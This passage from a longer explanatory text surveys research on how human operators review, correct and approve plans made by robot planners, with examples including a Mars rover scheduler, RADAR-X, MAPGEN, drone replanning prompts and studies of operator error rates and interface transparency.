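It remains unclear how much redrawing improves the cuts. Parekh and colleagues tested the sensors but ran no experiments on the graphical interface, because they held that displaying a cut and tracking a mouse do not affect the robot's performance. People's corrections, however, might well affect it. In a demonstration for 20 experts, half from meat processing and half from robotics, the mode that displayed the planned cut received better ratings than the fully autonomous one, but the experts ranked the two modes about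 equally.

An operator who senses that a cut is wrong but cannot say why should still be able to stop it.

### Treating an alternative as a preference

Operators can also object to a plan by proposing an alternative. Krarup and colleagues turn the proposal into a constraint and plan again, but this produces no plan if parts of the proposal are incompatible. *RADAR-X*, by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, describes a decision-support system that looks for parts of the proposal it can keep.

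Their example is a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona, who has to put out a small fire. The chief dislikes the suggested plan and proposes four actions: send small engines, send big engines, post the news on social media, and address the media. The planning model rules out sending both kinds of engine. It also rules out addressing the media after the post, because journalists will already have picked up the news. The system first explains one of these conflicts, the one about the media, since that is enough to show that the whole proposal is impossible. It then treats the four actions as evidence of what the chief wants, and can find a new plan in three ways:

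1. **Closest plan.** The planner may leave out any proposed action, but each omission adds a large penalty to the plan's cost. The cheapest plan therefore keeps as much of the proposal as possible. In the example, it keeps the small engines and the media address.
2. **Conflict sets.** The system shows the chief which actions cannot go together, and the chief removes one from each group.
3. **Plausible sets.** The system lists the largest combinations that can work, such as big engines with a media address, and the chief picks one.

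The closest plan takes the least effort from the chief, but the planner has to guess which actions matter most to him or her. All four actions carry a similar penalty, and the planner left out the big engines, which the chief may have cared about most. The interface shows the actions the planner kept in green and the others in red, so the chief can see the guess and change it.

The other two methods query the chief directly but require a longer search through subsets of the proposal. A proposal with *n* actions has 2ⁿ subsets, so the chief's four actions have 16 and ten actions would have 1,024. With one conflict in the proposal, each method took eight or nine seconds. With two conflicts, each took about 30 seconds, and computing the explanation took another 51 seconds. Valmeekam and colleagues consider this acceptable for important missions, where people deliberate over the final decision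 anyway. It would be slow for someone who wanted to try many small changes.

If the chief's alternative is possible but scores worse on the planner's cost measure, the system reports the difference and lets the chief insist on the alternative. This rule is sensible because the chief may have a reason that the measure leaves out.

Valmeekam and colleagues studied explanations with 35 students and did not test whether the revised plans were closer to what people wanted. Their study does give some evidence of how willing people are to put forward an alternative. Each student chose a plan and then saw a different suggestion from the system. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 12 asked why the system had not suggested their own plan, and 20 asked why it chose its plan over all others. RADAR-X cannot infer preferences from an alternative that the operator never enters. Valmeekam and colleagues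 expect experts with a stake in a mission to ask about their own alternatives more often. This is plausible, but the study included no such experts.

### Moving one activity

Operators should be able to make a small change to a plan without writing out a new proposal. MAPGEN let them drag an activity to a different start time within the range the planner allowed. Bresina and colleagues call this a constrained move.

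To find that range for the rover's drive, let *a*, *d* and *p* be the start times of the arm measurement, drive and panorama. As long as the planner keeps its current order, they must satisfy:

- *a* ≥ 10:00
- *d* ≥ *a* + 60 minutes
- *p* ≥ *d* + 90 minutes
- *p* + 30 minutes ≤ 13:30

The first two lines mean that the drive cannot start before 11:00. The last line means that the panorama must start by 13:00, so the drive must start by 11:30. The operator can drag the drive only within this half-hour range. Every time in the range belongs to at least one valid timetable, so wherever the operator drops the drive, the planner can fit the other activities around it.

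Suppose the operator moves it to 11:20:

| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arm measurement | 10:00–11:00 | 10:00–11:00 |
| Drive | 11:00–12:30 | 11:20–12:50 |
| Panorama | 12:30–13:00 | 12:50–13:20 |

The arm measurement could now start as late as 10:20, and the panorama could start at any time from 12:50 to 13:00. To choose between such options, MAPGEN kept a reference schedule, which it updated as the plan changed, and displayed the valid timetable that differed from it least. The arm measurement therefore stayed where it was, and the panorama moved only as far as the drive required.

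Operators could place activities roughly where they wanted them in the reference schedule, even if the result was not valid. They could then ask the planner to turn it into a working plan that kept each activity as close as possible to where they had placed it.

A constrained move cannot correct the original mistake in the rover's plan. If the operator drags the panorama to the left, it stops at 12:30, because the planner keeps the drive before it. A super-move, which lifts the planner's ordering decisions, lets the panorama move to 11:00 and the drive to 11:30, while the arm measurement stays at 10:00.

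Disturbing the current plan as little as possible makes the revision easier to check, since less of it is new. But it can keep the operator close to a mediocre plan, because a planner that stays near the current timetable may miss improvements like those Krarup and colleagues found by planning again.

The corrected order also might not last. MAPGEN kept an operator's changes unless they violated a constraint. If someone later added an activity that did not fit, the planner could move the panorama after the drive again, because the timetable records where the operator put the panorama but not why. To make the order permanent, the operator would have to enter it as a constraint.

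### Keeping part of a plan

Operators often object to only part of a plan. The rover's operator might accept the arm measurement at 10:00 and reject the rest. The other jobs could then be done in only two orders, so a "no" without an explanation would be enough to leave the planner with the right one.

However, the parts the operator accepts limit what the planner can change. If the operator also keeps the drive at 11:00, the panorama can no longer come before it, because the arm measurement takes up the hour from 10:00. The planner should report this conflict and show which accepted activity causes it.

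According to Bresina and colleagues, MAPGEN's operators asked for a way to protect parts of a plan like this, by preventing the planner from changing a chosen set of activities or anything within a stretch of time. Least disturbance gave weaker protection, because the planner could still move those activities to satisfy a rule. Bresina and colleagues also thought it would be useful for the planner to answer questions about partial solutions, such as which parts of a large panorama would fit when the whole did not.

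### Changing what the planner optimises

If a planner keeps proposing paths that are wrong in the same way, correcting them one at a time is inefficient. For example, a scout robot's paths might all be short but pass in full view of an enemy. The operator then needs to change the objective, the quantity the planner tries to maximize or minimize.

Shaikh, Goodrich and colleagues designed the Adverb Palette for this purpose in *Interactive multi-objective path planning through a palette-based user interface*. It has three adverbs: "quickly" favours short paths, "stealthily" favours paths that enemies are unlikely to see, and "safely" favours paths that stay away from obstacles. Each adverb has a colour. The operator mixes the colours like paint, and the map highlights the path that best matches the mixture. In another version, the operator sets three sliders whose values always add up to 100,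 so raising "safely" from 34 to 60 lowers the other two from 33 to 20 each.

The planner first computes a set of Pareto-optimal paths. A path is Pareto-optimal if no other path is better on every objective. The software then gives each path a score from 0 to 1 on each objective, where 1 is the best in the set and 0 the worst. If **h** is the operator's mixture and **p** a path's three scores, the software selects the path with the highest cosine similarity:

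match = (**h** · **p**) ÷ (|**h**| |**p**|)

This measures whether the two sets of numbers have similar proportions. It ignores their size, which can lead to a strange choice. Suppose the operator asks for half "quickly", half "safely" and no "stealthily", and the set contains these two paths:

| | Quickly | Stealthily | Safely | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path X | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.990 |
| Path Y | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.985 |

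Path Y is better than path X on both of the objectives the operator chose, speed and safety. The software would still select path X, because X's scores on those two objectives are equal to each other, which matches the operator's equal weights. Path X is in the set only because it is slightly stealthier, and the operator gave stealth no weight. An operator who saw only the highlighted path might not realise that a better one existed, though the interface draws all the other paths in grey, which gives the operator some chance to notice.

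The wording can also mislead operators. Shaikh and colleagues use "safely" to mean avoiding exposure to threats in their introduction, but keeping away from obstacles in the interface. An operator who chose "safely" to avoid enemies would get a path that stays well clear of walls and might expose the robot to them.

Operators cannot use a mixture of adverbs to object to one particular place, such as a courtyard they know is blocked. For such objections, Shaikh and colleagues offer a third version in which operators draw their own path through chosen points and see how it scores against the planner's best and worst. They compare the versions using only their own judgement and leave a user study for later. They note, for example, that the palette keeps earlier mixtures on the screen, whereas moving a slider replaces the previous setting.

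Scheduling raises a similar problem of combining preferences. When MAPGEN's builders later worked on letting scientists enter preferred times, they had to decide how to compare plans that satisfied some preferences better than others. The options Bresina and colleagues list include a utilitarian rule, which adds up how well a plan satisfies each preference, and a "weakest link" rule, which considers only the least satisfied one. Suppose one plan satisfies two preferences to degrees of 0.9 and 0.2, and another satisfies both to a degree of 0.5. The first plan scores higher under the utilitarian rule, by 1.1 to 1.0, but the second scores higher under the weakest link rule, by 0.5 to 0.2. Whoever chooses the rule therefore affects the plan, even if the scientists set every preference themselves.

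### Objections the planner cannot represent

All these methods work only if the planner can represent the operator's objection. If it can't, the operator has to substitute an objection that it can represent, which may be too strict or too loose.

Bresina and colleagues give the example of a spectrometer reading that must take place between 10:00 and 15:00, preferably near noon. Operators could enter the limits in MAPGEN but had few ways to express the preference. An operator could approximate it by narrowing the permitted time to something like 11:45–12:15, but the planner would then treat the narrower window as a requirement. If another activity filled that half-hour, the planner might leave the reading out, even though the scientists would have been happy to take it at 13:00. A later explanation of the omission would list the narrow limits among its reasons, and a colleague could mistake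 them for a real restriction. Operators could avoid this by adjusting the limits repeatedly, but Bresina and colleagues considered that too slow and too primitive.

The rover example shows how a substitute can be too loose. The rover's planning model contains no sites, so the operator has to replace "photograph the first site" with a rule about order, "drive last". This works on a day with one drive, but on a day with two it would allow the rover to take the panorama between the drives, at the second site.

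RADAR-X would have a related difficulty, because Valmeekam and colleagues assume that the user and the planner share goals and that only their models of the actions differ. If the operator proposed the panorama followed by the drive, the system could produce a valid plan in that order. But the goal would still be missing, and the planner could make the same mistake the next day.

An interface can at least record the operator's reason in ordinary words. The planner could not use a note saying "wrong site", but the people who maintain the planning model could read it and add the sites.

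## When the robot waits for approval, and what happens when it replans

While an operator studies a plan or asks for a better one, the robot may stand still, carry on with an earlier plan, or start the new one without waiting for an answer. Designers choose among these options when they build the approval gate, the point at which the software holds a plan until someone accepts it. They decide which plans need approval, how long the robot waits for it, and what the robot does if nobody answers.

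### How long a robot can wait

The rover's corrected plan, with the panorama before the drive, fills three of the four hours in the working window, so the rover can start as late as 11:00. An operator who receives the plan at 10:00 has an hour to review it. The original plan allowed only half an hour, because its panorama came last and had to end by 13:30.

Software can calculate this limit by finding the latest start time at which the plan still meets every constraint. After that time, accepting the plan would send the rover something it could no longer finish, so the software should withdraw the plan and compute another.

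If the limit passes without an answer, the robot can proceed, hold or take a safe fallback. Proceeding treats silence as consent, which would break O-Plan2's rule that someone must explicitly give permission to execute. Holding for a long time can drain the battery, even on a parked rover. Agrawal and colleagues point out that Perseverance uses more energy when awake and idle than its power source supplies. A hovering drone runs down its battery much faster and needs a fallback, such as flying back to base.

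These settings combine into three common arrangements:

| Arrangement | If nobody answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before every plan | The robot holds or takes the fallback. | Robots stand idle, and the operator may receive more plans than anyone could study. |
| Approval by exception | Routine plans run. Unusual ones hold or take the fallback. | The software has to recognise which plans are unusual. |
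| Veto within a time limit | The plan runs. | A busy or absent operator approves everything. |

Approval by exception, in which the software stops only plans that carry a warning, would not have stopped the rover's first plan, because that plan broke no rule. A veto would have helped only if the operator had enough time to understand the plan. If that takes three minutes, a 60-second veto period gives the operator little more than a notification.

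### How many robots one person can oversee

Suppose that each robot produces *r* plans an hour, that a review takes *m* minutes, and that the operator can spend a share *u* of the time on reviews. The largest number of robots is then:

*N* = 60*u* ÷ (*r* × *m*)

With four plans an hour and three minutes per review, each robot takes up 12 minutes of every hour. One person could oversee five robots by doing nothing else, but people do not work well at full stretch. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, built a computer model of operators in which their interventions start to lose value once they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The threshold comes from a model of one test system, so it is only a rough guide. It gives these limits:

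| Minutes per review | Reviews per robot per hour | Robots per operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 14 |

As the last row shows, approval by exception lets one operator oversee 14 robots instead of three if three-quarters of the plans run without review, but then nobody checks most of what the robots do.

The averages also don't show the effect of queues. If three robots submit plans at the same moment, the last one waits nine minutes for an answer. A veto period would have to be at least that long for every plan to get a full review. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) studied how automation could reduce such waits when one person supervises several processes.

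Shorter reviews also let each operator handle more robots, but *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* (Roth and Schulte, 2022) suggests a possible drawback. In its experiment, ten military helicopter pilots flew simulated missions with three drones and had to fit other units' requests to borrow the drones into their own plans. The planner gave no help in some missions, offered many workable solutions in others, and proposed a single solution in the rest.

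When given a single proposal, pilots responded about a third faster than with no help and rated their workload lowest. But their errors were about a quarter larger when the researchers froze the simulation and asked where the drones were. None of these differences was statistically significant. Roth and Schulte suspect that pilots remember a solution better when they work it out themselves. If so, approving a proposal quickly could leave an operator less prepared to judge the next change.

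### Interrupting operators with new plans

When conditions keep changing, a planner can find a slightly better plan every few seconds. Researchers at MIT tested how often the planner should prompt the operator to look at a new plan. In their simulation, one person supervised two unarmed drones, a robot boat and an armed drone. The operator sent them to search for hidden targets, identified the targets in camera images, answered text messages and approved weapon launches.

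In this system, vehicles could swap tasks among themselves without permission, as long as this did not affect the quality of the overall plan. The operator had to approve any change to the list of tasks and every weapon launch. If the operator ignored a new plan, the vehicles carried on with the last approved one.

According to Clare, when the system found a plan that scored at least 5 per cent better than the current one, it turned a button green and sounded an alert. The operator could press the button to compare the two schedules, then accept the new one, reject it or try to change it.

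Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, set the interval between prompts at 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Rapid replanning raised operators' workload and worsened mission results. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative also did worse than those who followed them. Operators chose whether to follow the prompts, so this difference does not prove that following them improves performance. About 35 per cent of participants found the planner frustrating.

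*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes a second experiment, in which operators could use a dial to set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds, or turn the prompts off. Each of 29 people did three 15-minute sessions, with the interval initially set to 30 seconds in one, 45 in another and 120 in the third, in varying order.

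| Starting interval | People who never changed it | Average interval over the session (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 93 seconds |

Operators used the dial in 62 per cent of the sessions but tended to stay near the starting value, so the designers' default had a lasting effect even though it was easy to change. Operators found fewer targets and tracked them for less of the time when they started at 30 seconds. They destroyed the largest number of hostile targets when they started at 45 seconds.

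The reason for these differences is unclear. On average, operators opened the schedule comparison about equally often whatever the starting interval, and the intervals they chose did not correlate with their results. The interruptions themselves may have partly caused the worse results.

The dial helped with workload, though it did not improve overall performance. In the earlier experiment, shorter intervals had kept operators busier, but with the dial their workload was similar in all three conditions.

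There may be no single best interval between replanning prompts. In their conference paper on the adjustable prompts, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere, Clare and Cummings report that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking. Both experiments measured mission success rather than how well operators judged the plans, so an interval that suited the mission might still have been too short for careful review.

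### Four reasons to involve the operator

Prompts don't have to come at regular intervals. *When does a human replan?* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2018) describes four triggers for reconsidering a robot's path. The paper builds on the Adverb Palette, in which the operator mixes objectives such as "quickly" and "stealthily".

- **Time.** The software shows the operator a new path at regular intervals.
- **Change in intent.** The current path no longer matches the operator's mixture. If an enemy moves towards a stealthy path, for example, the path's stealth score falls. The software prompts the operator when the match drops below a threshold.
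- **A different kind of route.** The new path goes around an obstacle on the other side. Mathematicians say that two such paths belong to different homotopy classes, because nobody could bend one into the other without crossing the obstacle.
- **The operator's initiative.** The operator pauses the robot and puts it on a new path.

At each trigger, the map shows the current path as a dashed line and the new one as a solid line, and the operator chooses to stay or switch. The designers planned to leave at least one timed prompt between any two prompts of the second and third kinds, to avoid irritating the operator.

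In *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning*, Shaikh and Goodrich then asked 50 people online about the three automatic triggers. Participants saw three still images for each trigger and rated how satisfied they were that the robot had asked for advice, from 1 (extremely satisfied) to 5 (extremely dissatisfied). The ratings averaged 2.9 for timed prompts, 2.1 for changes in intent and 1.9 for different routes.

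Participants seem to have cared mainly about whether the new path was worth taking. One of the timed prompts scored 2.0, about as well as the other triggers, and participants tended to recommend the new path in that image. In eight of the nine images, satisfaction with the prompt correlated significantly with willingness to switch. The survey used still images, so it cannot show how people would react to repeated interruptions during a mission.

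Timed prompts may still be worth keeping. A change-in-intent trigger depends on the objectives in the software, so it would not respond if the operator learned that a courtyard was blocked. A timed prompt makes the operator look at the path even when the software has detected nothing wrong.

The robot in the survey also stopped whenever it needed advice. Stopping suits many situations, but it is a poor default when the robot needs advice because an enemy is approaching.

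### A scheduler on Mars

Perseverance cannot wait for an operator to approve each schedule change, because radio signals are delayed and the rover is in contact with the team for only part of the day. Yet its activities rarely take exactly as long as the team expects. Agrawal and colleagues report that activities on the earlier Curiosity rover finished 28 per cent sooner than predicted on average. With fixed start times, Curiosity had to sit idle until the next activity was due.

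Since 5 October 2023, Perseverance has used an onboard scheduler to adjust its own timetable. The team on Earth writes a plan file with the activities and their constraints, and the rover decides when to carry them out. It also decides when to sleep and when to heat its motors and instruments. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, lists the events that start a new round of scheduling:

- a new plan takes effect
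- the rover wakes up
- an activity fails, or the rover's software vetoes or aborts it
- an activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set margin
- a timer runs out, so that the rover revises its schedule every hour while awake.

Rescheduling more often would let the rover respond sooner to changes. However, its processor runs at only 133 megahertz and has many other tasks (JPL, 2022).

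By 25 September 2025, according to Chien, the scheduler had carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days. It had run 10,688 times, or about 28 times for each plan from Earth. During those plans, the rover completed 11,864 activities, drove 17.4 kilometres and took eight rock cores. One core, from the rock Cheyava Falls, contains a potential sign of ancient life. The scheduler was still in use when Chien, Francis and Gaines described its work in 2026.

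The team can also mark activities as optional, which the rover does only if it has energy and time to spare. Over more than 300 Martian days, the rover completed 96 per cent of these, adding about 7.7 per cent to its activities. Before the scheduler launched, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* forecast energy savings of up to 20 per cent and science campaigns that took 25 per cent fewer days. The figures for optional activities are consistent with these forecasts but do not test either one.

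Chien reports very few anomalies, none of which made the team go back to fixed timetables. This is good evidence that the scheduler can run a rover reliably. But Chien helped develop the scheduler, and the figures do not measure how often it produced a timetable the scientists would have rejected.

### Approving limits instead of a timetable

Perseverance's team approves a set of goals and limits that many timetables can satisfy. Some limits apply to a single activity, such as when it may start, and others apply to the whole plan, such as the minimum battery charge. The team also chooses which activities may start early if the rover is ready.

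To review such a plan, an operator needs to see how the timetable could vary. A tool can show this by running the scheduler repeatedly with different durations. Suppose the three-job rover has the order arm measurement, panorama, drive as a constraint, and the arm measurement may take more or less than an hour:

| Arm measurement | Panorama | Drive |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 10:45–11:15 | 11:15–12:45 |
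| 60 minutes | 11:00–11:30 | 11:30–13:00 |
| 105 minutes | 11:45–12:15 | 12:15–13:45 |
| 130 minutes | 12:10–12:40 | Left out: it would end at 14:10 |

The whole table shows the operator that a long arm measurement could make the rover miss its drive, whereas a single timetable would show only the second row. To protect the drive, the team could set a cutoff that ends the measurement by 12:00, even if it is incomplete. The scientists would then have to decide whether the drive is worth an unfinished measurement.

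Agrawal and colleagues describe ground tools for Perseverance that predict how the onboard scheduler may behave and later help reconstruct what it did. The predictions are more trustworthy because the ground and onboard schedulers share an algorithm. Crosscheck is part of the same ground system.

These predictions still depend on good estimates of how much each duration can vary. Chien writes that a model of this risk would make it possible to warn the team about brittle plans, in which a small delay causes an important activity to fail. In one of Chien's examples, a drive must not start too late, and the team can protect it by setting a cutoff for the activity before it.

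Nobody can examine every possible timetable. A plan with only ten points at which the schedule could go one of two ways has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible timetables. The engineers testing Perseverance's scheduler had the same problem, so they mostly tested its abilities one at a time and also turned plans the rover had already carried out on Mars into tests. More than 150 staff took a training course before the scheduler went into service.

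### When a changed plan should return to the operator

The robot can be allowed to make any change within the approved limits and required to get permission for anything else. This rule works only if the limits cover everything the operator relied on when approving the plan.

Suppose the operator approves the rover's corrected timetable, with the panorama before the drive, but nobody enters that order as a constraint. At 11:00 the camera is still too cold to use, so the onboard scheduler starts the drive then and moves the panorama to 12:30. Every job still meets its limits, but the rover photographs the wrong site again. The operator had approved the right order, but the approval covered only the written limits.

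If the order were a constraint, the rover would have to wait for the camera. It would have time to do so, because the panorama can start as late as 12:00 and still leave time for the drive. An interface could help by showing the operator timetables that satisfy the limits but differ from the expected one. If the operator saw the drive come first in one of them, they could add the missing rule before the plan left Earth.

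The operator should review a changed plan if the change affects a reason for the original approval. This includes changes that require the robot to drop a required goal, take a different kind of route or do something it cannot undo. The size of a change is a poor guide, because a drive that starts 40 minutes late may do no harm, while swapping two jobs can make a photograph useless. Similarly, vehicles in MIT's simulation could trade tasks freely but needed approval for every weapon launch.

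A Mars rover may not get an answer before its working window closes, so the team has to decide in advance what the rover should do if it cannot meet all the limits. For example, they might decide that it should keep the panorama and drop the drive.

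## How often operators catch bad plans

Holding a plan for approval protects the robot only if the operator can tell bad plans from good ones. Three measures describe how well an operator does this:

- the *correct rejection rate*, which is the share of bad plans that the operator rejects
- the *wrong rejection rate*, which is the share of good plans that the operator rejects
- the time each review takes.

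The correct rejection rate means little without the second measure, because an operator who rejects every plan has a perfect rate but the robot never does any work.

### Two hundred plans

Suppose a planner produces 200 plans and 10 of them are bad. The reviewer catches 70 per cent of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the good ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
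| **Good plans** | 171 | 19 | 190 |
| **Bad plans** | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| **Total** | 174 | 26 | 200 |

Three bad plans reach the robot, and only 7 of the 26 rejections are right. The reviewer judges 178 plans correctly, or 89 per cent, whereas someone who approved every plan without looking would be right on 95 per cent.

The review stops seven bad plans but also rejects 19 good ones. Ignoring the reviewer's time, the review is worthwhile if a bad plan does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

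An operator can also make fewer mistakes of one kind by making more of the other, without getting better at telling good plans from bad. This reviewer's sensitivity, *d*′, is about 1.8, close to that of novices who used a headset to judge whether a robot arm would hit something. If the same reviewer objected more readily and wrongly rejected 20 per cent of the good plans, the statistical model behind *d*′ predicts that they would correctly reject about 83 per cent of the bad ones. The reviewer would then reject one more bad plan and 19 more good ones.

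Now suppose the planner improves, so that only 2 of the 200 plans are bad. A reviewer with the original rates would catch 1.4 bad plans on average and reject 19.8 good ones. Only about one rejection in 15 would be right, and a bad plan would have to do 14 times as much harm as a needless rejection to justify the review. In general, if *b* is the share of plans that are bad, *h* the correct rejection rate and *f* the wrong rejection rate, then:

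share of rejections that are right = *bh* ÷ (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is small, the good plans so outnumber the bad ones that even a low wrong rejection rate produces most of the rejections.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the reviewer stays just as alert when faults are rare. At three minutes per review, an operator would see a bad plan about once an hour in the first case and once every five hours in the second, and any doubts about the plans in between would be unfounded. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists consistent reliability among the conditions that lead people to trust automation too much, along with inexperience and a high workload.

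Rare faults also make a reviewer's performance hard to measure. If an operator catches 7 of 10 bad plans, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. If 2 in every 200 plans are bad, the team would need about 1,000 plans to collect ten bad ones. It is more practical to plant known faults in practice plans, as researchers do to test the effect of an interface.

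### Showing reasons and doubts

Much of this research concerns transparency, meaning how much of the planner's goals, reasons and predictions an interface shows. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle in simulated missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice.

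Plan A was wrong in three missions out of eight, because of something the agent had not taken into account, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review of this research, gives the results:

| What the interface showed | Rejected plan A when it was wrong | Accepted plan A when it was right |
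|---|---|---|
| The plans only | About 55% | About 76% |
| Also the agent's reasons, such as vehicle speed and sensor coverage | 67% | 87% |
| Also what the agent was unsure about, such as the effect of fog on speed | 81% | 89% |

Participants accepted about 45 per cent of the wrong recommendations when they saw only the plans, but 19 per cent when they also saw the reasons and uncertainties. They also rejected fewer of the right recommendations, so greater suspicion alone can't explain the improvement. A rough calculation from these averages gives a *d*′, which measures how well participants distinguished right recommendations from wrong ones, of 0.8 with the plans alone, 1.6 with reasons added and 2.1 with both reasons and uncertainties.

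Showing the planner's reasons helped operators both accept good plans and reject bad ones. Adding its doubts raised correct rejections by 14 percentage points but correct acceptances by only two. This makes sense because a warning about fog, for example, matters most when fog would make the plan fail. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time when operators saw this additional information.

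The task was easier than most plan reviews in one respect, because whenever plan A was wrong, plan B was right. Participants who doubted the recommendation therefore had a good alternative. Someone choosing at random would have rejected half the wrong recommendations. An operator who reviews a single plan has to reject it without knowing whether a better one exists.

It is also hard to tell which information helped. Bhaskara describes the highest level as adding uncertainty, while Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, say that it also gave participants predicted outcomes. A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues separated the two by using one interface that gave reasons, a second that added predicted outcomes, and a third that added uncertainty as well.

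Barnes and colleagues report that uncertainty information improved performance, most clearly in correct rejections, but did not significantly raise trust. Bhaskara notes that Stowers and colleagues did not report full statistics, and that participants rated the version with uncertainty as the least usable. The follow-up therefore supports the first experiment's findings only modestly.

Its interface did have one feature that seems especially useful for plan review. The agent reported a piece of information it lacked and what it had assumed in its place. In one example, the search time was uncertain, and the agent assumed the vehicles would find the missing man quickly. An operator who knew the man was hiding could immediately see why the plan might fail.

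A similar note on the rover's plan, such as "assumes that the panorama may show any site", would have pointed to the fault, but the planner could not have produced it because its model contained no sites. Planners can list the assumptions they make about things in their models, and designers can add standing warnings about known gaps, but neither method will reveal an omission that nobody has noticed.

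### When extra information made reviews worse

Wright and colleagues found that adding further information could undo the benefit of giving reasons. In their simulation, each participant supervised a convoy made up of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the route, such as dense fog. When the convoy approached one, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the participant accepted or rejected it.

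The commander sent messages saying whether each hazard was real or had cleared. RoboLeader did not use these messages properly, and 6 of its 18 suggestions over three half-hour missions were wrong. Participants also had to spot hostile people in camera images and answer the commander's questions. A message arrived about every 30 seconds.

The researchers split the participants into three groups of 20. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw the reason for it, and the third also saw how many hours ago RoboLeader had received its information.

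In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the convoy's current route. In the second, with 60 new participants, it also showed hazards on the detour. RoboLeader's reasons in the second experiment covered every icon and how much weight it had given each one. The percentages below come from the average number of mistakes in each group. The trust scale runs from 12 to 84.

| Hazards on the map | RoboLeader's message | Wrong suggestions rejected | Good suggestions rejected | Trust |
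|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route | Suggestion only | 46% | 7% | 58.6 |
| Current route | With reason | 81% | 9% | 54.4 |
| Current route | With reason and age of information | 56% | 6% | 61.6 |
| Both routes | Suggestion only | 83% | 31% | 51.0 |
| Both routes | With reason | 85% | 32% | 51.8 |
| Both routes | With reason and age of information | 75% | 26% | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, adding the reason greatly increased correct rejections, and adding the age of the information removed most of that gain. Both differences were statistically significant. But people varied widely within the groups. Eight participants accepted all six wrong suggestions, and 17 accepted none. Six of the eight who accepted them all had seen no reasons.

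Participants who also saw the age of the information trusted RoboLeader significantly more than those who saw only the reason, although they caught fewer of its mistakes. They also felt less time pressure and frustration, and did better on questions about the people and objects around the convoy. A designer who relied on questionnaires or a test of general awareness would therefore have chosen the interface that was worse for catching mistakes.

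Wright and colleagues think the age of the information was ambiguous. They had told participants what the number meant but not how to use it. A six-hour-old report of fog might be out of date, or the fog might still be there. That ambiguity would explain the contrast with the study by Mercado and colleagues, whose interface showed which part of the plan was in doubt. But Wright and colleagues did not test a group that had learned how to use the ages, so the problem could also have been the amount of information or something else about the task.

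The study counts every acceptance of a wrong suggestion as complacent behaviour. Participants had received the messages they needed to spot the errors, so these acceptances fit the usual definition of over-reliance, which is accepting a machine's plan when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. But the count does not distinguish participants who ignored the commander's message from those who read it and misunderstood it. A shorter message might help those who misunderstood without making those who ignored it more careful.

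The instructions may also have encouraged participants to accept detours. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route. A cautious person could have accepted a needless detour, thinking it would do no harm.

### Catching more errors by objecting more often

When the map showed hazards on both routes, even participants who were given no reasons rejected most of RoboLeader's wrong suggestions. Their correct rejection rate was 83 per cent, compared with 46 per cent in a group that also saw no reasons and differed only in its map. Wright and colleagues take this as strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency.

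But their wrong rejection rate rose from 7 to 31 per cent. A rough calculation of *d*′ from the averages gives 1.4 with hazards on one route and 1.5 with hazards on both, so by this measure the fuller map barely improved people's ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones. It mainly made them more willing to reject suggestions, perhaps because they could now see dangers on the detour.

The comparison is even less favourable for participants who saw reasons, whose *d*′ fell from about 2.2 in the first experiment to 1.5 in the second and whose average number of correct decisions fell from 15.7 to 13.3 out of 18. The map may not have caused the drop, because RoboLeader's messages were also longer in the second experiment. If 10 of 200 plans were bad, these participants would stop about 8 bad plans and 17 good ones at their rates from the first experiment, and 8 or 9 bad plans and 60 good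 ones at their rates from the second.

The extra objections might still be worthwhile. If a bad route could kill people and rejecting a detour would lose only a few minutes, a team may prefer the more suspicious operator. But the team could get much the same effect without building a new display, by telling operators to object whenever they are unsure.

Participants in the second experiment also spent longer on each wrong suggestion, 11 to 12 seconds instead of 7 to 8. Longer reviews were therefore associated with more rejections of every kind, but not clearly with better judgement.

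### Pilots and the computer's route

Participants in these experiments judged suggestions the computer had already made. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how such suggestions affect what experts look at. They asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to replan flights around bad weather.

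Ten pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer calculated the fuel use and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within set limits on turbulence and rain. For the remaining ten, the computer also proposed a route automatically at the start of each case.

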